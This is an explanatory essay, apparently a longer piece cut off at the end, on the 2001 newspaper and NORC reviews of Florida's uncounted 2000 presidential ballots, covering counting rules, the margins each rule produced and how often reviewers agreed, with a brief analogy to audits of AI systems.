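# Can Later Recounts Establish Who Won? The Florida Ballot Project and Retrospective Audits of AI Incidents

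## The Florida vote of 2000 and the newspapers' reviews of its ballots

The United States presidential election of 7 November 2000 was decided in Florida, where the Republican George W. Bush beat the Democrat Al Gore by an official margin of 537 votes out of almost six million. Winning the state gave Bush all 25 of its votes in the Electoral College, which formally elects the president, and brought his total to 271, one more than he needed. Counting machines had recorded no valid choice for president on about 175,000 Florida ballots, more than 300 times the margin, and the US Supreme Court stopped an unfinished hand count of some of them. In 2001 two groups of news organisations paid accountants and survey researchers to examine the ballots. The winner in these reviews depended on which ballots one included and which marks one accepted as votes.

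Both reviews were retrospective audits, which are investigations done after an event using records made at the time. The records were cards and sheets of paper that voters had marked. Investigators who want to know what an AI system did are in a similar position, with logs and stored text instead of ballots.

### How a ballot went uncounted

Florida let its 67 counties choose their own voting equipment. According to the Florida Senate's *Review of the Voting Irregularities of the 2000 Presidential Election* (2001), 24 counties used punch cards, 41 used optical ballots, one used lever machines, and one counted paper ballots by hand.

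A punch card carries rows of small pre-cut pieces called chads. In the 15 counties with the Votomatic system, the card showed only numbers. The voter slid it into a metal sleeve with the candidates' names on it, pushed out the right chad with a stylus and dropped the card in a box. A machine at a central office later read the holes. If the voter pushed too softly, or if county staff had let old chads pile up inside the device, the chad could stay attached by one or more corners, or stay in place with only a dent, which election officials call a dimple. The other nine punch-card counties used Datavote, whose spring-driven punch left far fewer partly detached chads.

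An optical ballot is a printed sheet on which the voter fills in an oval beside a name, or joins the two halves of an arrow, for a scanner to read. In 26 counties, voters fed their own ballots into a scanner at the polling place, and most of these counties had set the scanner to return ballots with mistakes. The 26 counties failed to record a presidential vote on 0.79% of ballots. In the 15 counties that scanned ballots centrally, the figure was 5.69%, worse than the 3.83% for punch cards. Florida allowed its voting systems no more than one counting error in a million ballots, so the Florida Senate staff attributed nearly all of these failures to people, mostly voters, and said that confusing ballot designs contributed a good deal.

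The uncounted ballots were either undervotes, on which the machine detected no choice for president, or overvotes, on which it detected more than one. The newspaper article *Many Voters Simply Did It Wrong* (2001) reports that reviewers eventually examined 61,190 undervotes and 113,820 overvotes.

Both terms describe what a machine detected, and a person looking at the same ballot may see something else. An undervote may be blank because the voter wanted nobody, or it may have a dimple, an X next to the oval, or an oval filled in with red ink, which infrared scanners cannot detect. Most overvotes do show votes for two or more candidates. But some voters filled in the oval for their candidate and then wrote the same name in the write-in space, which the scanner counted as two choices. Some counties accepted these ballots and others rejected them.

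### The dispute

The first count put Bush ahead by 1,784 votes. Florida law required an automatic recount when the margin was half a percent or less, and by 10 November his lead had dropped to 327. In that recount, some counties ran their ballots through the machines again, while others only checked the memory cards for arithmetic errors.

On 9 November Gore's side asked for hand recounts in four counties that usually voted Democratic: Miami-Dade, Broward, Palm Beach and Volusia. CBS News later pointed out that Gore chose this over an official review of every rejected ballot in the state. The county canvassing boards, the local panels that certify election results, had to finish the recounts by a deadline that the Florida Supreme Court moved to 26 November. Volusia and Broward finished in time, and the state included their new totals, but Palm Beach missed the deadline. Miami-Dade began on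 19 November, decided to look only at its 10,750 undervotes, and then stopped because it could not finish even those in time. On 26 November the state certified Bush as the winner by 537 votes, 2,912,790 to 2,912,253.

Gore went to court the next day. Florida law allowed a losing candidate to contest an election on the ground that officials had rejected enough legal votes to change the result or place it in doubt. A trial judge ruled against Gore on 4 December. Four days later, the Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to three in *Albert Gore, Jr., and Joseph I. Lieberman vs. Katherine Harris* (2000) and ordered a hand count of the undervotes in every county that had not already made one. Bush's lawyers had argued that the law required any recount to include all votes statewide, but the court disagreed and left out the overvotes.

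Following the state's election statute, the Florida Supreme Court held that a ballot was a legal vote if it showed a "clear indication of the intent of the voter". The court gave the counties no rule about dimples or hanging chads, so each canvassing board had to decide for itself what counted as a clear indication.

Counting started on 9 December, and the US Supreme Court halted it the same day. On 12 December, in *Bush v. Gore*, the court held that the recount violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which requires a state to treat its citizens alike. Seven of the nine justices saw a serious constitutional problem in the way Florida was recounting, but only five agreed to end the recount because the deadline Florida was trying to meet ran out that night. The Florida Senate staff listed the court's objections. Boards applied different standards from county to county, and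 sometimes within one county. The state had certified partial recounts from some places and full ones from others. The recount order covered undervotes but not overvotes. Boards had staffed counting teams with people untrained in reading ballots, and observers could not object during the count.

When Gore conceded on 13 December, no one had carefully examined most of the uncounted ballots. As many as two dozen canvassing boards had declined to examine any of theirs.

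### The Miami Herald and USA Today review

Florida is one of the few states where members of the public may inspect ballots after an election. The Miami Herald hired the accounting firm BDO Seidman to do this, and the firm's staff examined their first ballots on 18 December 2000 and their last undervote on 13 March 2001. USA Today joined the review in January. The main account of the review is Dennis Cauchon's USA Today article of 4 April 2001. A congressman had it reprinted in full in the Congressional Record, as part of *Newspapers' Recount Shows George W. Bush Won Election* (2001).

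The newspapers wanted to know what would have happened if the US Supreme Court had let the hand count continue. Martin Baron, the Herald's executive editor, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Recount Would Have Increased Bush Win, Papers Say* that many Americans were asking the same question. The accountants began with undervotes because those were the ballots the Florida court had ordered counted.

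County officials sorted out the ballots and held them up, and 27 accountants wrote down what they saw. In Miami-Dade, CBS News reported, a Herald reporter also sat in and made a separate record of every card, which took more than 80 hours over nearly three weeks. The Nation's *In the Field of Chads*, a first-hand account of viewing the same county's cards one at a time, reports eyestrain after about two hours. The Republican Party sent people to every inspection in the state, and some of them took detailed notes. The Democrats mostly stayed away, reasoning that nobody would believe the result if both parties argued over it during the inspections.

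The accountants did not decide what was a vote. They reported marks, and the newspapers then applied four counting rules, that is, rules about which marks on a ballot count as a vote:

- The lenient rule, which Gore had advocated, accepted any alteration to a chad, down to a dimple.
- The Palm Beach rule, named after the county whose board used it, accepted a dimple for president only if the same card had dimples in other races.
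- The two-corner rule required at least two detached corners. Most states with well-defined rules on chads use this one.
- The strict rule accepted only chads that had come out completely.

USA Today also had to choose a starting point. It accepted the hand counts that boards had already finished in seven counties and 139 Miami-Dade precincts, including those the state had never certified. Accepting them cut Bush's lead to 188 votes before the accountants' findings were added. This is reasonable for the question the newspapers were asking, because those counts were already complete when the US Supreme Court stopped the rest. But it means that the published totals reflect one uniform rule in most of the state and whatever standard the local board had used in the places already counted.

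The April results did not cover overvotes. A second stage, with six more Florida newspapers as partners, included them. CNN's *Bush would win recount of disputed ballots* (2001) put the number of ballots in that study at 171,908.

### The Florida Ballot Project

The second review was planned from the start to be larger. Its sponsors were the Associated Press, CNN, The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal, the St. Petersburg Times, The Palm Beach Post and Tribune Publishing, which owned the Los Angeles Times and several other papers. They hired the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey research institute at the University of Chicago, to inspect both undervotes and overvotes in every county. PBS NewsHour's *Media to Count Florida Ballots* (2001) put the expected cost at more than $500,000, about what the Herald and its partners spent on their review.

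NORC's archive description, *2000 Florida Ballots Project* (2015), states that the institute's goal was to assess how reliable Florida's three major types of ballot system were. NORC did not set out to name a winner. A University of Chicago spokesman told the student newspaper The Daily Tar Heel in February 2001, "This is not a recount." *Reliability of the Uncertified Ballots in the 2000 Presidential Election in Florida* (Wolter, Jergovic and colleagues, 2003), which the institute's own team wrote for statisticians, calls the project an "in-depth inventory". The sponsors did want to know who would have won, and they worked it out themselves from NORC's data. So a statement like "NORC found that Gore won" (or that Bush did) credits the institute with a calculation that the newspapers made.

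*Democracy Counts* (Keating 2002) gives the fullest account of the method, which Dan Keating of The Washington Post designed with Ford Fessenden of The New York Times.

The designers first studied how each kind of voting equipment could fail and wrote a code for each failure. The codes for a punch card ranged from a dimple, through one detached corner, to a chad that was gone. Testers tried the codes on the main types of ballot and reported marks that no code fitted, and the designers revised the list. Reviewers were to use these codes to describe everything in the presidential and US Senate sections of a ballot, and to add a note about anything odd, such as handwriting or a tear. The central decision in the design was that reviewers would never say whether a ballot contained a vote. Florida had no agreed counting rule, so a reviewer who answered "vote" or "no vote" would have been applying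 one without stating it. With a description such as "one corner detached", anyone can later apply a different rule and get a different total from the same records. Reviewers still had to use judgement, for example to decide whether a faint mark was a dent.

NORC then recruited the reviewers. Each applicant took an eye test and filled in a questionnaire on political bias, which NORC used to exclude activists but not people with ordinary political preferences. Those who passed took a standard training course with practice ballots. NORC invited the people it hired to state their party and their vote in 2000, and released the answers with the data so that others could check whether Republicans and Democrats read the ballots differently.

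Fieldwork ran from the start of February 2001 through April. County staff first separated the uncounted ballots from the millions of counted ones, by machine where they could. Reviewers worked in teams of three under an experienced leader, who made sure that they coded the ballots independently and then sent the coding sheets to Chicago. Florida law did not let the reviewers touch the ballots, so county officials held each one up, as they had for the accountants. Every team had a photographer's light box, because whether a dent is visible can depend on the lighting. NORC compared the number of ballots it saw in each precinct with the election-day figures and sent teams back to several counties where the numbers fell short, continuing these visits until late May.

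The original plan was for three reviewers to examine every ballot. NORC tried this on overvotes in three counties, one for each main type of equipment, and the reviewers agreed so often that the consortium cut the number to one for overvotes. Most overvotes therefore have no second opinion. Three people still examined each undervote, whose marks were fainter and harder to classify. NORC also checked the reviewers' consistency. After a team finished a precinct, its leader could have the same undervotes brought out again later that day, and the reviewers, who did not know which precincts would come back, coded them a second time.

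The news organisations in the consortium barred themselves from seeing any results until NORC had collected all the data. The stated purpose was to prevent leaks, but the embargo also meant that no editor could suggest changing the method after seeing partial totals.

Counting rules came in only after that. A working group of journalists from the consortium agreed on uniform rules and on several sets of ballots to apply them to, such as undervotes only or all uncounted ballots. To reconstruct the recount that the US Supreme Court had stopped, the Florida newspapers in the group asked the county canvassing boards which marks they had been accepting in December and whether they had been counting overvotes too. A computer then applied each rule to every coded ballot in the chosen set. The consortium's members published their stories in November 2001.

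NORC released the data publicly. The main file has one record for each of 175,010 ballots and lists each reviewer's codes separately. Other files contain the second codings, the reviewers' comments (5,407 ballots received at least one) and the reviewers' personal characteristics.

Keating treats the results as the best available approximation of what was on the ballots, but not as a firm prediction of what officials would have decided in a real recount. Canvassing boards discuss a ballot and decide together, often with party observers in the room, whereas the project's coders worked in isolation and left the rest to a computer.

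### One ballot from mark to vote

Suppose a voter in a Votomatic county wants to vote for Gore, whose chad in that county is number 5. The voter presses the stylus lightly, and one corner of the chad comes loose. The card reader detects no hole in the presidential section and records an undervote.

Three months later a county official holds the card over a light box. Reviewers A and B each record one detached corner on chad 5. Reviewer C, at a slightly worse angle, sees only a dimple. All three record the other presidential chads as untouched. In Chicago, NORC enters the three descriptions under chad 5 in the raw file. A second version of the file, which NORC calls aligned, replaces the chad number with the candidate's name, so the same three descriptions now appear under Gore.

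To produce a vote, the computer also needs the counting rule and an agreement rule, which sets how many reviewers must see a vote before it counts.

| Counting rule | A | B | C | If two of three must agree | If all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimple or more | yes | yes | yes | Gore | Gore |
| One corner or more | yes | yes | no | Gore | no vote |
| Two corners or more | no | no | no | no vote | no vote |
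| Fully punched | no | no | no | no vote | no vote |

Keating generally required two of the three reviewers to agree, and checked only whether each reviewer's description met the rule. A stricter test would require the reviewers to have seen exactly the same mark. On this card, A and B would then agree but C would not, so the vote would not count if all three had to agree, even under the dimple rule.

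A looser rule can also remove votes. Suppose the card also had a dimple at Bush's chad, and all three reviewers saw it. Under the dimple rule, the card would show two choices and count for no one. Under the stricter one-corner rule, the dimple would not matter, and with two of the three reviewers agreeing, the card would still count for Gore.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the recount includes this card at all. If the card comes from outside the four counties that Gore named in November, a reconstruction of the four-county recount excludes it, whatever its markings, while a statewide recount of undervotes includes it.

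## How the counting rule and the choice of ballots changed the winner

In the consortium's data, the choice of ballots mattered much more than the counting rule, although the public argument in 2000 was mostly about which marks, especially dimples, should count as votes. Gore won under every counting rule the news organisations tried when they included every uncounted ballot in the state. Bush won each of the more limited recounts that Gore had requested or the Florida Supreme Court had ordered.

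### The consortium's margins

In *Split decision in Bush, Gore ballot review*, Tanner and Crenson (2001) reported six statewide results for the Associated Press, four of which Keating also lists. The table shows all six, followed by Keating's results for limited sets of ballots.

| Set of ballots | Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All uncounted ballots | The rule each county said it would use | Gore by 171 |
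| All uncounted ballots | Fully punched chads, and only limited marks on optical ballots | Gore by 115 |
| All uncounted ballots | Any dimple, or any mark for a candidate on an optical ballot | Gore by 107 |
| All uncounted ballots | At least two detached corners | Gore by 105 |
| All uncounted ballots | At least one detached corner, or any optical mark | Gore by 60 |
| All uncounted ballots | Palm Beach rule | Gore by 42 |
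| All uncounted ballots in Gore's four counties | Not given | Bush by 225 |
| Undervotes statewide, as the Florida Supreme Court ordered | Not given | Bush by 430 |
| The ballots each county was actually recounting | The rule each county said it would use | Bush by 493 |
| None (certified result) | | Bush by 537 |

The Associated Press gave Gore's margin as 42 to 171 votes because it included the Palm Beach and two-corner rules. Keating's table omits both, so its smallest margin for Gore is 60 votes.

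Gore's best result comes from the least uniform count, which lets every county keep its own rule. That is roughly what the US Supreme Court had objected to. The 493-vote result for Bush also applies different rules in different counties. Some refuse to recount anything and others count overvotes as well as undervotes, because that is what their canvassing boards told reporters.

Changing the counting rule moved Gore's statewide margin by at most 129 votes, even though many cards had dimples. By Keating's figures for Votomatic undervotes, with two of three reviewers agreeing, the two-corner rule produces 1,477 votes for Bush or Gore and gives Bush a net gain of 425. The dimple rule produces 17,833 votes and gives Bush a net gain of 417. Accepting dimples and single detached corners therefore adds more than 16,000 votes, but they split almost evenly between the two candidates.

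### Why undervotes helped Bush and overvotes helped Gore

Keating also broke down the net gains by ballot type, using the dimple rule for punch cards and accepting any mark for a candidate on optical ballots.

| Equipment | Undervotes | Overvotes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votomatic punch cards | Bush +416 | Gore +225 | Bush +191 |
| Datavote punch cards | Bush +24 | Bush +2 | Bush +26 |
| Optical ballots | Gore +140 | Gore +662 | Gore +802 |
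| Total | Bush +300 | Gore +885 | Gore +585 |

A recount of undervotes alone adds to Bush's lead under this rule. Including the overvotes wipes it out.

The totals here do not exactly reproduce the published margins. Subtracting Bush's certified lead of 537 from Gore's net gain of 585 leaves 48 votes, but the published margin under the dimple rule is 107. A correction to Orange County's starting total gave Gore a net 65 votes, which is close to the 59-vote difference.

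The 430-vote result for undervotes is smaller than 837, the sum of 537 and 300, partly because the stopped recount would have started from a smaller lead. The Florida Supreme Court (2000) had ordered the state to credit Gore with net gains of 215 votes from Palm Beach and 168 from part of Miami-Dade, which cuts 537 to 154. (Bush's lawyers put the Palm Beach figure at 176, and the court left the trial judge to settle it.) Most punch-card counties had also told reporters that they would require at least one detached corner, so a realistic reconstruction would not count every dimple as a vote.

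Keating concludes that Bush would have stayed ahead in a recount of any set smaller than all the ballots. This holds for the recounts in dispute, but not for every smaller set. By Keating's own numbers, Gore would have led by about 350 votes if only overvotes had been recounted, and by about 265 if only optical ballots had been. Neither candidate asked for either of these recounts.

The accountants found that undervotes depended more on how well a county maintained its machines than on who lived there. In a county that rarely cleaned out old chads, supporters of both candidates lost votes, and the undervotes split in about the same proportions as the official count. Bush won Duval County by 58% to 41%, and won its undervotes by 60% to 32% under the lenient rule, for a net gain of 930 votes. According to USA Today's April article, reprinted in the Congressional Record, both campaigns had assumed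 that punch-card undervotes would favour Gore, because they noticed that voters made the most punch-card errors in low-income and minority precincts, which usually vote Democratic. Gore's hopes were highest in places like Miami-Dade. There, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Recounts in Miami-Dade Find Bush a Fair Winner*, 1,555 undervotes had a mark that might count for Gore and 1,506 had one that might count for Bush.

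Optical ballots did not follow this pattern. The usual mistake on an optical undervote was marking an X or a check instead of filling in the oval, and Democratic voters made this mistake more often. Gore won Orange County by 50% to 48%, but won its undervotes by 64% to 33%. This gave him a net gain of 137 votes, about half of his total gain from optical undervotes in the USA Today study.

Race helps explain the difference between undervotes and overvotes. Keating compared precincts where at least 80% of voters were black with precincts where at least 80% were white. Voters in the two groups were about equally likely to leave a failed mark for one candidate, but black voters, more than 90% of whom supported Gore, were over five times as likely to overvote. Most of these overvotes could not be recovered, because a card with two clean punches can't be counted for either candidate. Reviewers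 could find a vote for a single candidate on only about 3% of overvotes, compared with 34% of undervotes.

### Voters who marked a candidate and wrote in the same name

Keating counts 3,729 recoverable overvotes, of which 3,008 were on optical ballots. About 12% of the overvotes on optical ballots were recoverable, compared with 1% or 2% of those on punch cards.

The most common kind was a ballot on which the voter had marked a candidate and written in the same name. These voters took the line marked "Write In Candidate" as an instruction, so they wrote their candidate's name there and filled in that oval too.

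Florida already had a rule for ballots on which the voter marked a candidate and also wrote in that candidate's name. A write-in made the ballot an overvote only if the name belonged to a qualified write-in candidate, meaning someone who had registered to run that way. Bush and Gore had not, since the ballot already listed them, so the write-in was void and the vote for the marked candidate stood. Several counties routinely checked for such ballots on election night and counted them, while others never looked. Unlike a dimple, two separate indications of the same candidate leave very little room for argument about what the voter meant, so the main obstacle to counting these ballots was administrative.

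Lake County attracted the most attention. The Orlando Sentinel examined its rejected ballots in December 2000 and found many on which the voter had marked a candidate and also written in the same name. The canvassing board had voted not to count these. Using NORC's data, the political scientist Walter Mebane later counted 435 write-in overvotes for Gore in Lake County and 208 for Bush (Mebane 2004, *The Wrong Man is President!*). The difference of 227 is more than two-fifths of Bush's certified lead. The ballot's layout may have contributed to these overvotes, because Lake printed all the presidential choices, including the write-in line, in a single column. Okaloosa County also refused to count such ballots, but had only about 1.2 of them for every 1,000 certified Gore votes, compared with almost 12 in Lake.

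Mebane also found that the counting rule matters within the overvotes. He calls a write-in unambiguous if the ballot has a mark for Bush or Gore, the same name written in, and no other marks, and ambiguous if it has further marks. Adding all of the write-ins to the certified result gives Gore a net 847 votes, enough to win, but the unambiguous ones alone do not overcome Bush's 537-vote lead. Some of the ambiguous ballots are probably readable. A voter may fill in the wrong oval, for example, then fill in the right one and write the name to make the correction clear, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the correction.

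This evidence is mostly missing for Votomatic cards. Voters wrote names on the ballot's envelope or stub, which none of the reviews inspected. NORC's reviewers could see only any duplicate cards officials had made to transcribe a write-in. A voter who punched the wrong hole and then wrote in a name to correct it would appear in the data as having chosen several candidates. The punch-card overvotes could therefore contain more clear votes than either review found.

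### The Miami Herald and USA Today margins

The newspapers published their undervote results in April 2001 and their combined results for undervotes and overvotes in May. For the May results, reporters examined 111,261 overvotes. CBS News' *Latest Fla. Recount Yields More Confusion* reports that they found a clear choice on 3,146: 1,871 for Gore, 1,189 for Bush and 86 for other candidates. Gore's net gain was therefore 682 votes.

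The May results that the newspapers published differ from the figures in the middle column below, which are the April results with 682 votes added for Gore, although one would expect the two to match.

| Counting rule | Undervotes only (April) | April result plus 682 for Gore | All ballots, as published (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (any dimple) | Bush by 1,665 | Bush by 983 | Gore by 332 |
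| Palm Beach | Bush by 884 | Bush by 202 | Gore by 242 |
| Two-corner | Bush by 363 | Gore by 319 | Bush by 407 |
| Strict (fully punched) | Gore by 3 | Gore by 685 | Bush by 152 |

Under the strict rule, Gore went from 3 votes ahead in April to 152 behind in May, even though the newspapers had added hundreds of votes for him. Under the lenient rule, he gained almost 2,000 votes. Something other than the overvotes must also have changed.

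Press accounts added to the confusion. CBS News attached the 407-vote margin to the "strictest" standard. But in CNN's *Bush Would Have Won Florida Using Common Election Standards* (2001), an interview with USA Today's Dennis Cauchon, the correspondent Jeanne Meserve gave 152 as the strict result. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan outlet summarising the USA Today figures, likewise gives 152 for clean punches and 407 for the two-corner rule. *Newspapers complete Florida recount* (2001), in The News Media & The Law, summarised the April results by measuring each change from Bush's certified lead of 537, but it described the 363-vote result as a gain of 174 for Bush when it was a loss of 174.

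The April figures started from the 188-vote lead that Bush still had after the completed hand counts. Under the lenient rule, Bush gained 8,302 votes to Gore's 6,559 on punch cards, and Gore gained 1,036 to Bush's 775 on optical ballots. Adding these votes to that lead puts Bush ahead by 1,670, five votes more than the published margin. USA Today cautioned that Gore's three-vote win under the strict rule was too small to mean much, given the chance of mistakes in the study.

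Accepting those earlier hand counts changed the winner under the most generous rule. PBS NewsHour's *Media Recount* (2001) reported that Gore would have won by 393 votes under that rule if the accountants' findings had replaced the hand counts, so that one rule applied to every county's undervotes. That is a swing of 2,058 votes from Bush's 1,665-vote win with the hand counts accepted, using the same counting rule and no overvotes. Consortium News, a partisan site with no connection to the newspapers' consortium, also gives Gore a win, by 299 votes, apparently under the Palm Beach rule. The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida election review shows Bush won, sort of* reported that a more generous rule in Palm Beach County alone might have given Gore the state.

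This probably explains much of what happened in May. If the newspapers had kept the April method, looser rules should still have helped Bush, but in the May results they help Gore, as they do when one rule applies to every county. The gap between the lenient and Palm Beach rules also fits. It is 90 votes in Gore's May margins and 94 between the April figures of 393 and 299, but 781 in the opposite direction in the main April results. So the newspapers seem to have re-judged at least some of the completed hand counts in May.

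The 682 overvotes cannot fully explain the result, because adding them to Gore's 393-vote lead would give him a lead of 1,075, not 332. About 740 votes therefore went the other way. Consortium News' *'Overvotes' for Gore* (2001) noted that the newspapers had subtracted some votes and later added them and others back, but could not identify which votes these were. The summaries of the May results do not state the starting total. They also repeat, as CNN did, that Gore could not have won without a hand count of overvotes. This conflicts with the same data's April result, in which Gore won by 393 votes on undervotes.

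### Why the two reviews disagree under strict rules

With all uncounted ballots included, the two reviews name the same winner under loose rules and different winners under strict ones.

| Counting rule | Herald and USA Today | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Any dimple | Gore by 332 | Gore by 107 |
| Palm Beach | Gore by 242 | Gore by 42 |
| Two-corner | Bush by 407 | Gore by 105 |
| Fully punched | Bush by 152 | Gore by 115 |

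In *Remember the Recount?*, Fessenden and Cauchon, leaders of the two projects, later wrote companion essays about their rivalry. The essays compare the projects' methods but do not explain this disagreement. Cauchon calls the findings "virtually identical" because Bush wins under some standards and Gore under others. For the full set of ballots, that is true only of his own review, since the consortium had Gore ahead under every standard.

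The consortium found Gore 225 and 200 votes worse off than the Herald and USA Today did under the two looser rules, but 512 and 267 votes better off under the two stricter ones. A mistake in one starting total cannot explain these differences, because it would have moved all four results in the same direction by the same amount.

The reviews did not examine exactly the same ballots. The Herald and USA Today examined 171,908, which was 543 undervotes and 2,559 overvotes fewer than NORC. At the rates Keating found, those 3,102 ballots would contain about 270 recoverable votes for all candidates, and almost all of them would have had to be for Gore to close even the 267-vote gap under the strict rule. The totals may hide larger differences, however, because the groups could easily have received different ballots from the same county. The Herald reported examining 64,826 undervotes, whereas USA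 Today reported 60,647 from what was supposed to be the same review. Consortium News quotes a New York Times report that Orange County could produce only 639 of its 966 undervotes for the newspapers. Fessenden recalls that the consortium paid for a new machine sort where a county had separated its ballots sloppily by hand, as in Sarasota.

The number of reviewers also differed. Cauchon's team began with accountants and switched to reporters after finding that their results agreed, while the consortium mostly required two of three reviewers to see a vote on an undervote. This difference seems to have little effect on the net result. By Keating's figures, using one randomly chosen NORC reviewer instead of requiring two of three would increase Bush's net gain from undervotes by about 35 votes under the dimple rule. Under the two-corner rule, the change on Votomatic cards would be about 2 votes.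 Applying these figures to Cauchon's team assumes that the accountants and reporters read cards much as NORC's reviewers did, which nobody tested directly.

The treatment of optical ballots is harder to rule out. The consortium's strictest rule accepted only limited marks on them, and its looser rules accepted any mark for a candidate. *Many Voters Simply Did It Wrong* describes a Jackson County ballot on which the voter had circled Gore's name, drawn huge arrows to it and written "Gore" on the write-in line, but left the oval empty. USA Today defined its four rules by the state of the chad, so it is unclear how it treated a ballot like this. On CNN, Cauchon said only that the strict rule accepted clean punches and "other certain votes". If the newspapers rejected many optical marks under the strict rule, Gore would have lost votes, because optical ballots were his best source of them.

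There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, CBS News treated Gore's 682 overvotes as a fixed gain, so only the punch-card rule was left to decide the outcome. Second, in April, Gore had overcome a 188-vote deficit under the strict rule. Keating's data show more fully punched undervotes for Bush than for Gore, so it is hard to see how Gore could have done this unless the newspapers were still counting optical marks.

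The treatment of completed hand counts is again the most likely explanation. The consortium left Volusia County out of its tallies because nobody could tell which of the ballots presented for review the county had already counted. In Broward, it used only the ballots that officials still considered undervotes or overvotes after their own recount. The votes that those two boards had already accepted therefore stayed in the total under every rule. Even the consortium's strict result includes any dimpled ballots that Broward's board had accepted as votes.

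If the newspapers re-judged Broward's ballots in May, their strict and two-corner rules would have taken away some of the votes Gore gained in the county's hand count. Bush's lead fell from 930 votes on 18 November to 537 at certification, after that hand count and some other late changes, so a few hundred votes were at stake. That is about enough to explain the difference, and re-judging would affect the strict results much more than the loose ones.

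This explanation is an inference, because the published accounts do not give the newspapers' starting total or say exactly which counties they re-judged in May. It also does not explain Gore's larger margins under the loose rules. The overvotes make those margins harder to explain, because the consortium found a net 885 votes for Gore under the dimple rule and the newspapers found only 682. BDO Seidman collected data in the counties that USA Today excluded in April, and NORC's file is public. Someone with both datasets could recalculate the May results with the certified Broward and Volusia totals held fixed and check whether Bush still wins under the strict rules.

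## How far the reviewers disagreed and which ballots were missing

When the consortium counted every previously uncounted ballot, Gore led by between 42 and 171 votes. Errors that would be trivial in most elections could create or erase a lead of that size. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about the marks on the same card, and the counties could not find all the ballots.

### Agreement on positions and agreement on votes

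NORC measured agreement by comparing what pairs of reviewers had recorded at each candidate's position on the same undervote. Keating reports that they agreed 95.9% of the time on Votomatic cards, 96.5% on Datavote cards and 99.1% on optical ballots.

These rates are high mainly because most positions are blank. Florida had ten presidential candidates, and few people voted for eight of them. Suppose one reviewer sees a dimple at Gore's chad and another sees no marks on the card. They agree on nine positions out of ten, which scores as 90% agreement, even though only one of them has found a possible vote. On Votomatic cards, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a chad was at least dimpled 88% of the time for Bush, 87% for Gore and 99% for the other candidates. The average over all ten positions is about 97%, although eight of them had almost nothing to do with who won.

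The trial that persuaded the consortium to use a single reviewer for most overvotes has the same problem. On 744 overvotes in Pasco County, pairs of reviewers agreed on 99% of positions, but all three reviewers described the whole presidential section the same way on only 92% of the ballots. The figures were 97.5% and 92% for 117 ballots in Polk County, and 98.5% and 95% for 331 in Nassau County.

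Keating therefore counted disagreements about votes instead of positions. He took the ballots that three people had examined and kept the 24,006 on which at least one of them saw a vote for Bush or Gore. Any dimple on a punch card counted as a vote, as did any mark for a candidate on an optical ballot. All three reviewers saw the vote on 15,884 of these ballots and disagreed about the other 8,122, or 33.8%.

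| Equipment and counting rule | At least one reviewer saw a vote | All three saw it | Share on which they split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votomatic, any dimple | 21,253 | 13,413 | 36.9% |
| Datavote, any dimple | 303 | 220 | 27.4% |
| Optical, any mark for a candidate | 2,450 | 2,251 | 8.1% |
| Votomatic, two-corner | 2,018 | 1,143 | 43.4% |
| Datavote, two-corner | 173 | 82 | 52.6% |

The 96% and 33.8% figures are both correct but have different denominators. With the blank undervotes included, the reviewers disagreed on roughly 13% of ballots. The 33.8% figure is the most useful of the three for judging a recount, because a card that everyone considers blank can't change the total.

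Reviewers agreed more often about individual chads under a stricter counting rule. Pairs of reviewers agreed 98% or 99% of the time about whether Bush's or Gore's chad on a Votomatic card had at least two detached corners. But the share of potential votes in dispute rose to 43.4%. Very few chads had two loose corners, so reviewers could easily agree that most did not qualify, but they often disagreed about the few that might. The stricter rule still put far fewer Votomatic cards in dispute, 875 instead of 7,840.

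Optical ballots were much easier to read, probably because they were designed for voters to read directly. Wolter and colleagues, whose article covers the reliability of the voting systems more generally, also found optical scanning better overall than punch cards, although no system was perfect.

### Why reviewers saw different things

NORC's re-coding test gives some idea of how much of the disagreement was chance. When reviewers coded the same undervotes again, they agreed with their own earlier descriptions 98.3% of the time, with individual reviewers ranging from 93.2% to 100%. Keating had no breakdown by equipment, and blank positions probably raise the overall figure too.

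Across all three types of equipment combined, two reviewers disagreed on about 3.7% of comparisons, while a single reviewer changed their own description about 1.7% of the time. If disagreement came only from momentary causes such as a bad angle or tired eyes, the two rates should be about equal. So perhaps half of the disagreement came from lasting differences between reviewers, such as their eyesight or how readily they called a shadow a dent. This estimate assumes that both rates measure the same thing on a similar mix of ballots, and that reviewers did not remember many cards from earlier in the day.

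NORC also checked whether the reviewers' sex and party made a difference. It found a significant effect on Votomatic cards but not on optical or Datavote ballots. Keating gives the results as odds, which convert to the following percentages.

| Reviewers | Found a mark on Bush's chad | Found a mark on Gore's chad |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| Women | 12.6% | 17.1% |
| Republicans | 16.8% | 17.3% |
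| Democrats | 13.6% | 17.8% |

Republicans found more marks for Bush and Democrats found slightly more for Gore, but the largest gap is between men and women on Bush's chad. Party can't fully explain that gap. Even if all the men were Republicans and all the women were Democrats, party would predict a gap of about 3 percentage points, and the actual gap is 5. Some of these differences could also reflect which counties the reviewers worked in, unless NORC compared reviewers of the same cards.

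In the Washington Examiner's *Florida 2000* (2001), the law professor Einer Elhauge, who had represented the Florida House of Representatives in the dispute, used the party figures to argue against hand recounts. Elhauge wrote that Democratic reviewers were 25% more likely than Republicans to deny that a mark was for Bush. That is close to the odds ratio, but it makes the gap sound larger than it was. Democrats recorded no mark on Bush's chad on about 86% of cards, and Republicans on about 83%.

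Still, three cards in a hundred is a lot when there are 53,215 Votomatic undervotes. If one reviewer had examined each card and every visible mark had counted, a pool made up only of Republicans would have produced a result almost 2,000 net votes better for Bush than a pool made up only of Democrats. The real pool was mixed, with 20% more Democrats than Republicans according to Elhauge. Compared with an evenly balanced pool, that imbalance would have cost Bush about 90 votes, and Gore's published lead under the dimple rule was only 107. This is a crude estimate. It ignores reviewers with no party, assumes that both parties' reviewers worked on similar cards, and leaves out the requirement that two of three reviewers agree. But it does mean that one can't dismiss Elhauge's concern about bias just because the screening excluded activists. (Elhauge adds that one Democratic reviewer had written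 articles calling Bush's victory a coup.)

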